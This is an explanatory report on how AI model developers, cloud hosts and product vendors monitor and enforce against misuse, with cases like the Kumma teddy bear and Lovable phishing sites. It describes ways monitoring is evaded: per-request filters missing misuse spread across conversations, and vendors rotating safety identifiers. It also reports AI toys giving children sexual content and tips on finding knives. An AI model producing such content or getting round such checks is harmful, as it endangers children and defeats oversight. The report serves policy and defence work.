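# Abuse monitoring by companies that build products on other firms' AI models

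## Who stands between the model and its users, and what can each of them see?

Abuse monitoring is the work of finding and stopping customers who use a company's service for fraud, harassment, malware or other forbidden purposes. This work is harder in generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request) because several firms often deliver one service together. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the large models. Thousands of others sell products that run on those models, such as customer-service chatbots, website builders, voice tools and companion apps. A vendor is a company that sells a product built on a model it did not train, though legal texts tend to say "deployer" or "downstream provider". The end user is the person or business using the vendor's product, and usually has no account with the company that trained the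 model.

Center for American Progress' *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) distinguishes two arrangements. In a first-party deployment, the developer offers its own model to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. In a third-party deployment, another company puts the model into its own product, as Snap did when it used OpenAI's technology to build Snapchat's My AI chatbot. A ChatGPT user who received a dangerous answer could report it directly to OpenAI, while a My AI user reported it to Snapchat. In 2024, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft required third-party deployers to forward such reports.

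### The chain of firms

The model developer, at the top of the chain, usually sells vendors access through an API (a programming interface). The vendor's software sends a request, the model's output comes back, and the developer bills the vendor by volume. Each request includes a secret key that identifies the vendor for billing but carries no information about the person using the vendor's product.

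Many vendors rent the model from a cloud host instead. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run other companies' models on their own machines and sell access alongside storage and computing power, so a vendor can build on Anthropic's Claude while paying only Amazon. An access intermediary may also be part of the chain. It sells customers one account and one bill for dozens of models, and its software forwards each request to the model the customer picks. The vendor comes next, followed by the end user.

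*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that one firm can hold several of these positions. OpenAI, for example, both trains models and runs a store for other people's applications. The paper also reports that Microsoft's service for renting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Those figures cover only one host and are three years old.

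AI products also affect people who don't buy them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses "recipient" for anyone who experiences an AI system's action without helping to produce it. If the system produces a phishing page, the recipient is the person who types in a password.

### Four kinds of vendor

The most familiar kind of vendor sells an application built on a rented model, such as Snapchat's My AI. The vendor designs the interface, writes instructions for the model and collects the subscription, while the model runs on another firm's machines. Because every request leaves the vendor's systems, that other firm is at least in a position to notice abuse.

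Access intermediaries add little to the model, but they put the developer much further from the people who use it. Some of their customers are vendors with customers of their own, so the developer may be three contracts away from the person typing.

Other vendors run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so the developer doesn't see the requests users send. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, the product of a 2024 workshop, distinguishes cases by who operates the model. A service that runs it for customers can monitor the traffic and enforce its terms, but monitoring may be infeasible once people run a downloaded copy on their own computers. If the vendor of a companion app rents bare machines and installs an open-weight model itself, it may be the only firm that ever examines the app's requests.

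Specialised tools, often for voice or video, mix rented and in-house models. A dubbing service might clone the speaker's voice with a model it trained and translate the script with one it rents. Such companies are a borderline case because the vendor is also the model developer for part of the product. Evidence about them is still useful because they sign up the same sort of customers as other application vendors, face the same frauds, and have published more than most about identity and consent.

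### One request, followed down the chain

In a hypothetical case, someone opens a free account with a website builder and asks for a login page with a particular bank's logo and colours. The page must have fields for the user name, the password and the code sent by text message, and forward whatever visitors enter to an address the person supplies. The builder rents its model through an intermediary and a cloud host. The table shows what each firm can learn.

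| | Vendor | Access intermediary | Cloud host | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | The end user's, if the account is a paid one | The vendor's | The intermediary's | Those of its direct customer, if any |
| Account history | The end user's sign-up, earlier projects and logins | The vendor's traffic | The intermediary's traffic | Traffic under one customer's key, where it receives traffic |
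| Prompt | Yes | Yes, as it passes through | Yes, on its machines | Depends on the host, the model and the contract |
| Hidden instructions | Yes, as their author | Yes, with the prompt | Yes, with the prompt | Same as for the prompt |
| Published page | Yes, if it also hosts the site | Only as any visitor could | Only if the site also sits on its servers | Only as any visitor could |
| Victim's complaint | Often | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |

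Before the vendor's software sends the prompt on, it adds hidden instructions that the end user does not normally see. These tell the model to act as a web designer and specify which programming tools it should use and what it should decline. The software may also add the earlier conversation and the existing code. Firms further up the chain receive all of this, and it can mislead them. A scammer's request for a bank login page looks ordinary inside a web-design product, and a contractor working for the real bank would send almost the same words.

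The vendor can tell the contractor from the criminal more easily than the model developer can, because it can see that the account is twenty minutes old, that the same connection opened five others this week, and that the form sends passwords to a messaging app. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that model developers have more technical expertise and resources, while the firms closer to use understand the context better. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that typically nobody in a chain of such firms can observe all the parts and how they interact. They think an open-weight model does not solve this, because the software around it can still be opaque.

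The table's entries for the prompt are the least settled, and they have changed within the past year. When a vendor rents a model directly from OpenAI, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content left out of those logs, an arrangement called zero data retention. They then become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's usage policies, which list forbidden uses and bind customers by contract. A vendor can also attach a safety identifier to each request, a pseudonymous code that lets OpenAI tell end users apart without learning their names.

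A model's developer used to see much less when customers used the model through a cloud host. Until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, prompts to every Claude model on Amazon's service stayed inside Amazon's systems and Anthropic never saw them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *Covered Models* page now says that data from its strongest models is retained for at least 30 days by default on every platform, with a temporary exemption for eligible business customers' internal applications. Certain products built on Claude may extend the exemption to their own business customers. Older Claude models keep their previous settings.

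Hosts also differ. Microsoft analyses prompts and outputs for harmful content and for patterns that suggest a breach of its terms. Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default for partners' models and open models, but it requires customers using Fable 5 to share prompts and responses with Anthropic. So the developer may be able to see the prompts sent to one product but not those sent to a competing product that uses the same model.

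Checking each prompt on arrival can miss misuse that is spread over several requests, which is a reason to keep the prompts. A criminal building a fake bank page can ask for a login form, then a navy header, then a different logo, then a new destination for the data, perhaps from two accounts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks under zero retention examine interactions one at a time, and that some serious misuse is only visible across several. OpenAI's answer is to let automated systems search related requests in storage that the customer controls, or that only the customer can decrypt. OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert but none of the content. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar design, in which flags go straight to the customer, whose staff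 determine whether each one is misuse or a false alarm.

Both designs grew out of talks with banks, hospitals and other large organisations that mostly police their own employees. When the customer is a vendor, though, the first person who can read the evidence against a user works for the company that user pays.

Once the page goes live, the builder can inspect the finished site and its traffic. Victims complain to the bank, and the bank or a security firm writes to whoever hosts the site. The model developer may never hear about any of this.

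Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* describes a similar real case at Lovable, a website builder that at the time gave free accounts up to five prompts a day and free hosting. In June 2025 the security firm found a campaign of nearly 3,500 messages leading to a fake UPS site on Lovable. The site collected card details and text-message codes and posted them to a channel on the messaging app Telegram. Its creator had built it from a project named "ups-flow-harvester", which any other user could copy and redirect to a different Telegram channel. Lovable removed the project after Proofpoint reported it. The company also matched Proofpoint's wider findings to a cluster that its own safety staff had already discovered, and took down hundreds of domains that week. By its own account, it introduced checks on prompts and daily scans of published projects in July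 2025, the two places where a website builder can see more than anyone else in the chain.

### Four jobs, and a test

People use "monitoring" loosely for four separate jobs, and a firm can do one of them well while neglecting the rest.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who a customer is and what they want the service for. They range from confirming an email address to examining a passport or company records, and they can happen at sign-up or later, for instance when somebody asks to publish a page in a bank's name. In abuse detection, software or people review requests, outputs and account behaviour to find forbidden use. Enforcement is the firm's response to that use, which can include blocking a request, issuing a warning, taking down content, banning the customer or referring them to the police. Reporting means telling others what the firm found and did. A vendor might alert the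 model developer, warn a bank whose name was misused, or publish a transparency report with the number of violations and actions over a period.

The jobs depend on each other. Partnership on AI observes that enforcement relies on user logins. Enforcement is therefore weak when users can replace a login for free. The criminal in our example loses a page, opens another free account with a different email address, and restores the page within hours.

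Monitoring is meaningful if it finds a fair share of the abuse at a tolerable rate of false alarms, the person responsible can't easily escape the consequences, and outsiders can check that the monitoring happens.

The first condition is hard to meet because abuse is rare. Suppose a vendor's customers publish a million pages a month and one in a thousand is a phishing page. A scanner that catches 90% of the phishing pages and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. If the vendor deletes every flagged page, it will remove about eleven legitimate pages for every phishing page. Human review can sort the alarms, and Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without it, but it is expensive for a small vendor. There is no agreed figure for a "fair share" or a "tolerable rate", and both should vary with the harm. A vendor can reasonably accept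 more false alarms for child abuse imagery than for spam.

Measuring the share also requires an estimate of the abuse nobody caught, and counts by outside security firms vary widely. Proofpoint detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable links in email each month from February 2025. Trend Micro listed 43 abusive sites on Lovable in an analysis of fake verification pages. The firms counted different things, and neither figure covers all abuse on Lovable.

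A ban is effective when the banned person cannot easily return. Distance from the end user hinders enforcing bans more than any other part of the work. A developer that sees only the vendor's key can block a single request or cut off the vendor and all its honest customers, but it has few options in between unless the vendor passes on some way to tell users apart. A vendor can ban the individual, but if it leaves the criminal's template open for others to copy, as with the UPS page, other people can still use it.

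Companies volunteer little information that outsiders could use to check their monitoring. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents of AI harm to the filings that companies registered with the US securities regulator must make, and found that the companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Those filings are written for investors, so they are unlikely to mention a banned phisher, and most privately held vendors don't make them. Outsiders therefore have to rely on what they can observe or test themselves. Website builders are easy to examine because their abusive pages are public, and Proofpoint's researchers were able to open an account on one and produce a working phishing site in one or two prompts. Abuse involving a companion app or a cloned voice on a telephone call happens in private. An outsider can test whether such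 a product refuses a request, but not whether anyone at the company notices large numbers of them.

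## What do model developers require of the vendors they supply, and do they enforce it?

A model developer can control the vendors it supplies in two main ways. It can review each product before launch, or let vendors launch freely and monitor their traffic for violations. OpenAI once did both, but stopped reviewing ordinary products in November 2022. Most of its requirements for vendors of those products are now in documents they accept at sign-up.

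### OpenAI's move from review to monitoring

The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when vendors were paying to use GPT-3, an early text model. The first entries concern whole products more than individual prompts. That February, OpenAI clarified that it did not permit tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts, and in March it added detailed requirements for uses it judged case by case. OpenAI called the document "Use case guidelines" until November 2021.

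Vendors needed OpenAI's approval before they went live. The review form, which OpenAI later replaced with a simpler one, asked for a LinkedIn profile, a company name, a website and the purpose of the product. Applicants had to film each feature for up to two minutes and include at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input to show how the product handled it. They also had to state how much text a user could enter and receive, who their customers were, and how they would limit the risks. OpenAI suggested measures such as rate limits, content filters, human review and "monitoring processes". It typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal.

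OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021, when tens of thousands of programmers and companies were already using its platform. It still reviewed their apps before launch (OpenAI, 2021).

OpenAI scaled back its review during 2022. On 25 October it told vendors that they could launch as soon as they had submitted their details, provided they complied with its policies. The registration form from this stage asked for a description of about two sentences and one short screen recording. Vendors had to confirm that they were following the policy and sending an ID for each end user, similar to today's safety identifier.

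Two weeks later, on 9 November, OpenAI stopped requiring registration at all and said it would use automated and manual monitoring instead. This was three weeks before it released ChatGPT. In the thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, a member of its developer forum quoted the company as saying it believed the change would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers".

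Review before launch has serious weaknesses. A two-minute video cannot show how a chatbot behaves after an hour of conversation. An applicant can also record a harmless version to deceive reviewers, or change the product in good faith the following week. Monitoring can catch these problems because it continues for as long as the vendor sends requests.

But monitoring starts with less information than the form provides. Someone who has read the form knows the product is a toy for young children, while a filter that examines a single request may get only a question about matches, which would be unremarkable from an adult. OpenAI was already monitoring for misuse in 2021, so the 2022 change removed a safeguard as much as it replaced one.

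Later revisions merged the separate rules for products and content, and in October 2025 OpenAI adopted one set of policies for all its services. The version in force since 20 November 2026 again requires access intermediaries to get prior approval, but it expressly exempts applications that only use OpenAI's models to power their features, so a website builder or a toymaker still doesn't need approval to launch.

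### What the current policies ask of a vendor

Most of OpenAI's policy is a list of forbidden uses, such as fraud, malware and harassment, that applies equally to people using ChatGPT and companies building products on the model. A few recent changes are aimed more directly at companies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional involved. The current version prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others, and also bars any suggestion that the AI holds professional credentials. OpenAI offers vendors content moderation tools, but the policy does not require vendors to use them.

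Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more explicit about the chain of firms. It covers anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's models, including customers who use Claude through a cloud host or authorised reseller, and the end users of products built on Claude. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may issue a warning or slow, limit, suspend or end the account's access.

The policy also requires vendors to disclose that a consumer-facing chatbot is an AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Vendors whose products serve minors must follow additional guidelines. In high-risk areas such as medicine, law, credit and hiring, a qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before it reaches someone who might rely on it. If a vendor connects Claude to machinery that could injure people, a qualified person must be able to stop the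 machinery at any time, and it must have safety limits that work independently of the model.

Anthropic's usage policy does not require ordinary vendors to find out who their users are, scan their requests or tell Anthropic about the abuse they discover. Anthropic's help article *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API* calls safety a shared responsibility and describes committed partners as "a second line of defense". It recommends that vendors use Claude as a filter to identify and prevent violations, tell users they are dealing with an AI, and have a qualified professional review sensitive content. The usage policy already requires the last two for many products, but the filter, which is the measure that would detect abuse, is entirely voluntary.

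The two companies' rules also differ on erotic content. Anthropic forbids erotic chats altogether. OpenAI's current list forbids sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and the sexualisation of minors, but has no general ban on erotic content for adults. A companion app that lets customers switch between the two companies' models must therefore either filter each company's models separately or apply Anthropic's stricter rule to everyone.

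### How the rules reach end users

OpenAI's *Business terms* let a vendor build the API into its own products. They incorporate the usage policies, so the vendor accepts those policies by signing up. The end user usually signs nothing with OpenAI. Anthropic's policy is meant to cover end users directly, but the disclosure it requires of chatbots need not mention Claude or Anthropic, so people may be subject to the rules of a company they do not know they are dealing with. In practice the vendor has to write the rules into its own terms, because it is the one with contracts with both the developer and the end user.

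Vendors may leave out some of a developer's rules when they copy them into their own policies. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the usage policies of 30 model developers as of April 2024. Klyman read each policy line by line, listed the 127 distinct uses that at least one of them prohibited, and recorded which policies named each use in nearly identical words. Anthropic's policy named 69, the most of any developer, and OpenAI's named 46.

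Together, which Klyman also describes as a distributor of other firms' models, named only 7 prohibited uses in its own terms, while Meta's licence for its open-weight model Llama 2 named 44. The two differ less in substance than in the number of uses they name, because all 30 policies ban illegal content in general terms and more than 40 of the 127 uses are potentially illegal.

Klyman also compared policies in pairs, counting a match when both named a use or both left it out. Amazon distributed models from Anthropic and other developers, and Anthropic's policy matched the others' on less than 60% of the 127 uses. Amazon would therefore need to enforce each model's policy separately or adopt a combined policy that applied the strictest rule on every subject. Tools for filtering prompts and responses were publicly available, but Klyman found "little evidence" that deployers had used them.

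Klyman's remark about "deployers" referred to cloud hosts and large platforms such as Amazon Web Services and Salesforce. Klyman did not examine sellers of chatbots or website builders, which usually have fewer policies to apply than Amazon and fewer people to apply them. The finding also covers only what companies had made public, so some may have been enforcing the rules without announcing it.

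The chain of contracts is weaker still for open-weight models. Their usage rules are in a copyright licence, and Klyman notes that it is unclear whether copyright protects a model at all. The licence also may not require a company that builds on the model to enforce the rules against its own customers. Developers lose little by adding prohibitions they cannot enforce, and Klyman suggests that weak enforcement may partly explain why developers of open-weight models list slightly more prohibited uses on average than other developers do.

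Klyman argues that usage policies move responsibility for risky uses away from developers and distributors and onto users. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require anyone who uses the model to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from that use. A vendor whose companion app runs on Llama has that obligation, and can try to pass it on in its own terms.

Under its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI covers vendors that use its API against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. One exception depends on what the vendor or its end users knew or should have known, so a vendor can lose this protection because of users it has never identified. This gives a careful vendor a reason to know its users better, at least where copyright is concerned.

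Contracts like these probably influence companies more than individuals. Klyman expects businesses to comply because they fear lawsuits, but doubts that a usage policy will change how the average person behaves. For example, a clause that forbids asking a chatbot about self-harm does nothing for the person asking, but a vendor that has accepted the clause could build a safeguard.

### The reviews of 2024 and what has changed since

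In 2024 several reviewers tried to find out whether developers enforced their policies. In the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford researchers had scored ten leading developers on how much they disclosed. All ten published their permitted and prohibited uses, according to Klyman's blog post about the same research. Only three disclosed how they enforced the rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

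The Center for American Progress, a think tank, published its first report on vendors in February 2024. *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level* described developers' safety measures in their own products as minimal and their requirements for third parties as "almost nonexistent". Developers told vendors to follow a usage policy, but outsiders could not tell whether anyone checked that they did.

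Enforcement lagged behind the rules even in OpenAI's own GPT Store, a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT. Hundreds of "AI girlfriend" bots appeared within two days of the store's opening, although OpenAI had just prohibited bots dedicated to romantic companionship.

The think tank wanted content filters on by default, with vendors required to justify turning them off. It also wanted end users to be able to report problems to the developer as well as the vendor. It argued that a vendor breaking the developer's rules has no reason to forward complaints that reveal this.

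Six months later, the Center for American Progress again reviewed the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta and found that none had made the recommended changes. All six offered safety tools, but vendors could generally leave them off. Microsoft was a partial exception, because customers that wanted weaker abuse monitoring for the OpenAI models it hosted had to apply, answer detailed questions about their organisation and fit one of seven narrow uses.

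Both reviews relied on published documents, which are good evidence of what developers publicly required but weak evidence of what their staff did in private. The reviews are also more than two years old, and some of the gaps have closed. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes how the company uses classifiers, matching against known files and human reviewers to find violations. It also lists possible penalties, the factors for choosing between them, and a route for appeals. In January 2024, OpenAI's policy covered monitoring and penalties in two sentences. Outsiders can also report misuse to OpenAI. Anthropic's policy, which the think tank had dismissed as barely a page long, now sets out penalties and vendors' duties in detail.

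The gaps that concern vendors have closed less. OpenAI lists six kinds of penalty, but four mainly affect its own services, such as hiding a customised bot from its store or removing a forum post. The two relevant to a company that rents the model are a warning and the restriction or loss of its account. Neither OpenAI's current policy nor Anthropic's contains a rule that vendors pass on complaints from their end users. Filtering is still optional for most vendors.

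### The bear that came back

In November 2025 OpenAI cut off FoloToy, a Singapore company that sold a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma. The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund had discovered the problem when it tested four toys containing AI chatbots for its report *Trouble in Toyland* (2025). It found that some would discuss sex in depth and tell a child where to find matches or knives.

Kumma was the worst of them on sexual subjects. AFP reports in Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025) that when researchers mentioned "kink", the bear immediately explained it and asked about the user's own preferences. In conversations lasting up to an hour, it went on to describe sex positions. The researchers had introduced the subject, which a small child is unlikely to do, but the bear kept adding new sexual topics unprompted.

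OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of the report. Its spokesperson told NPR that the rules on minors apply to every company using the API and that "we monitor and enforce them", according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). The known sequence of events suggests that this monitoring was not effective, because a children's toy running on GPT-4o had been producing sexual conversations and OpenAI announced action only after outsiders had published transcripts. OpenAI might have flagged the account earlier without acting, but it has given no indication that it did.

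After OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its model, the company withdrew all its products and said it would audit their safety. It had first promised to withdraw only the bear, Futurism reported. FoloToy was also facing bad publicity, so it is impossible to tell how much the suspension influenced its decision.

The toys were back on sale after about a week. Accounts of what was inside them conflict:

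- Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the models that customers could choose for the bear.
- Gizmodo reported that FoloToy's website described its toys as "powered by GPT-4o", the model involved in the original scandal.
- AFP checked the website on 27 November and found that it named Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

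Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy answered when Futurism asked whether OpenAI had restored access. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that several months later OpenAI told PIRG the ban still stood, while FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened an account under another name, used one of OpenAI's open-weight models under the wrong label, or rented GPT-5.1 through another company. Only OpenAI and FoloToy can settle the matter, and OpenAI declined to clarify it.

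Even a perfectly enforced ban would have removed only one of the several models that Kumma's owners could choose from. The tests in which the bear explained where to find knives and how to light matches used a model from the French developer Mistral. A vendor that loses one supplier can switch to another in days. The sanction works best against a company whose product depends on one particular model, and least well against one that already offers its customers a choice of models.

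A similar problem arose a month later with another toymaker, Alilo. After testers reported sexual conversations with AI toys, a journalist asked OpenAI about Alilo. OpenAI replied that it had no direct relationship with the company and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. It was investigating whether Alilo's traffic was reaching its API some other way, which it had to know before it could decide on a penalty.

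These cases are a skewed sample. A developer's response becomes news when a consumer group exposes a vendor, but the public may never hear about it if the developer's own staff catch a vendor and quietly close its account. The toy cases show that serious violations can reach shops undetected, but they can't be used to estimate what share of violations developers find themselves.

Developers' rules may also discourage the outsiders who find such cases. Klyman cites research finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from its usage policy. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for protection. OpenAI's current policy still forbids "unsolicited safety testing". A consumer group that opens an account and builds an imitation toy to test what it says could plausibly be breaking that rule.

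### What developers ask at sign-up

In a study published in March 2026, PIRG researchers applied for access to the models of OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic to see whether any of these companies would question someone who wanted to make a product for children. According to Landymore, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and required little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the researchers planned to use its models and whether the product was for minors.

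The researchers then used three of the platforms to build a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, taking less than 15 minutes each time. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so Anthropic's sign-up questions did not prevent the experiment. A sign-up question is useful only if the answer affects how the developer treats the account, for example by triggering a review or stricter filters.

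The study also found more than two dozen toys whose sellers advertised them as running on leading AI models. Google prohibits the use of its models in products for minors, yet sellers claimed that at least five toys contained its Gemini models. The FoloToy case is a reason to treat these advertising claims with caution, and small toymakers have an obvious motive to advertise a famous model.

A search of online shops was enough to find these products. If the claims are true, Google was failing to enforce an outright ban, and if not, it was at least letting toymakers use its name to sell products it says it forbids.

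OpenAI takes a different position from Google. It permits several toymakers to use its models and has said that the toymakers are responsible for keeping minors safe. In response to the study, it said it also runs classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, to help stop people from using its services to harm minors. R. J. Cross, who co-wrote the study, objected that companies that have not released child-safe versions of their own chatbots were letting anyone with a credit card build a children's product from the same technology.

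Cross suggested that a developer should at least have a list of everyone who has said they want to make a product for children. OpenAI's 2021 form would have produced one, because it asked about each product's purpose and customers. OpenAI would not have found Kumma's worst conversations from the list, since they took much longer to develop than a two-minute film lasts, but it would have known which accounts to test for an hour. Dishonest vendors could stay off the list by lying, but the developer could then close their accounts for the false answer, without arguing over what a particular conversation meant.

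PIRG repeated its toy tests in November 2026, this time with seven products. Two of them, a stuffed panda from GoLabs and a bunny from Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers and told the researchers where to find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The panda gave a ten-point list of places in a house to look for knives. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on, as Kumma's had a year earlier.

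Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys the group had flagged, as Belsky reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (2026). Retailers can do this without knowing which model a toy contains, but before acting, a developer has to confirm that the toy uses its model and identify the account paying for it.

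## How is abuse detected when a vendor stands between developer and user?

A developer that notices something dangerous in a vendor's traffic has to decide whether to act against the vendor or one of the vendor's users.

### OpenAI's warnings and blocks

OpenAI's written procedure begins with the vendor's account. Since releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI has used classifiers to sort requests by risk. If requests from a customer's account repeatedly reach the high-risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole account's access to GPT-5.

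That week gives an honest vendor time to find the responsible user in its records and warn or ban them. A negligent vendor can keep serving the same user for several days, although OpenAI may refuse individual requests in the meantime.

OpenAI also has milder measures aimed at a single user. It can briefly hold back an answer that would normally appear word by word, run further checks, and show the answer only if it passes. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks that user from its models.

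These measures cover a narrow range of abuse. OpenAI introduced them to keep people from obtaining hazardous information, and says it may currently block users for suspicious biological or chemical activity. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a parallel set of checks for hacking on the models that OpenAI rates as most capable of it. That procedure also involves a seven-day period, but there it appears to be the length of a suspension, and a vendor that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal before it ends. Neither document mentions fraud, harassment or sexual content, which are more likely to trouble a website builder or a companion app. OpenAI forbids those uses and monitors for them too, but vendors can't assume the same timetable applies.

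### The safety identifier

OpenAI can block a single user only if the vendor sends safety identifiers. The vendor's software creates each identifier by running something stable, such as the user's email address or internal account number, through a hash function, which turns text into a string of characters. The same input always produces the same string, and the input is hard to recover from the string. The vendor attaches the identifier to every request that user makes. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests sending an identifier for the browsing session instead.

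The identifier replaced an older field called "user" that served the same purpose, according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. OpenAI required such IDs in 2022 but now only recommends them. A vendor that uses them must add them separately to its text, image and live voice requests, because the code does not carry over from one interface to another.

Suppose one of a website builder's 40,000 customers keeps asking it for code to break into other people's servers. If the builder attaches a customer identifier to each request, OpenAI may suspend only the customer responsible, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the builder's whole account, and the other 39,999 customers lose the service too. OpenAI can also notify the builder's software automatically when it warns or deactivates an identifier, so the builder can start its own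 investigation.

This gives vendors a good commercial reason to send identifiers. But a block applies to an identifier that the vendor generates. If the banned customer opens another account with a new email address, the vendor's software will generate a new identifier and OpenAI will see a new user. OpenAI therefore tells vendors to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and warns that a vendor can still lose its own access after repeated violations. How well a vendor can keep blocked users out depends largely on what it checks at sign-up.

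OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so if it blocks an honest person by mistake, the obvious remedy is for the vendor to issue that person a new one. A dishonest vendor could do the same for an abuser. It could even send a new identifier with every request, making one heavy abuser look like hundreds of people who each asked a single odd question. OpenAI might become suspicious of an account whose users never return, but it can't directly check that each identifier stands for one person.

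### User IDs at Anthropic and abuse monitoring on Azure

According to Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*, vendors may also choose whether to pass on hashed user IDs, which help Anthropic pinpoint violations. Anthropic's software development kit has a field for these IDs, with instructions to leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers.

The rest of Anthropic's advice covers what vendors can do themselves, in rising order of effort. At a minimum, a vendor should store an ID with each request so that it can find offending content, and should warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders. It can also limit users to a set list of prompts, or ask Anthropic to turn on free filters that check prompts in real time. The most thorough vendors would have staff review prompts that Claude or another classifier has marked as harmful. In an older statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*,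 Anthropic describes its own monitoring system, in which violations by users and customers trigger automatic action or human review once they pass certain thresholds, which change over time.

Microsoft monitors the OpenAI models it rents out through Azure, its cloud service. Classifiers first label harmful prompts and outputs by category and severity. Other software then looks for patterns in a customer's traffic, including how often harmful content appears and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts, in which someone tries to get a model to ignore its safety rules, count as a sign of intent. A language model may then review a sample of the flagged material, and Microsoft staff may review it when the automated result is too uncertain. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing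 access.

Customers who do not want Microsoft's staff to read their prompts can apply for what Microsoft calls modified abuse monitoring. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers and partners that are managed by one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme, and some advanced models have stricter criteria. A small vendor that signed up online would probably not qualify.

For approved customers, Microsoft stops storing prompts for human review, but its automated systems may still examine them as they arrive. If those systems find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access. It may also ask the customer to turn human review back on to reduce the risk of further restrictions. Until the customer agrees, Microsoft has to rely on automated findings that its staff cannot check against the prompts.

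Azure also has optional fields for an end user's ID and network address, but they mainly help the vendor's own security staff. Microsoft adds this information to its security alerts so that the staff can block a user or link several alerts to the same person. The ID comes from Microsoft's login system for organisations, so it suits a company's internal assistant better than a public companion app. If a programmer misspells a field's name, the request still goes through, so a vendor could believe it was labelling its users when it was not.

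### Detection without stored prompts

When a developer keeps prompts for 30 days, its staff can reread a conversation after a complaint, run a new classifier over last week's traffic, or compare two accounts that seem to be working together. Zero data retention removes the text they would need to do this. However, OpenAI still keeps, for staff to review, images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

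Automated checks still run while OpenAI processes each request. In its cybersecurity system, OpenAI compensates for the missing logs by blocking suspicious requests individually, sometimes partway through an answer. It can also restrict a user or a whole account once suspicious activity passes a threshold. OpenAI can therefore keep a running count of flags without keeping the prompts.

A count doesn't help when each request looks innocent. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) includes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A classifier that checks each request alone might reasonably pass both questions.

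Anthropic responded with the 30-day retention rule for its strongest models. In August 2026 it wrote that it expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not do the same. A week later OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which automatically searches across related requests while hiding their content from OpenAI's staff. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

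OpenAI now lists Private Safety Processing among its regular data options, in two forms. In the first, customers with zero retention can keep the prompts in storage they control. In the second, OpenAI can notify a customer in writing that a particular model no longer qualifies for zero retention. OpenAI then encrypts and stores that customer's prompts itself, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it.

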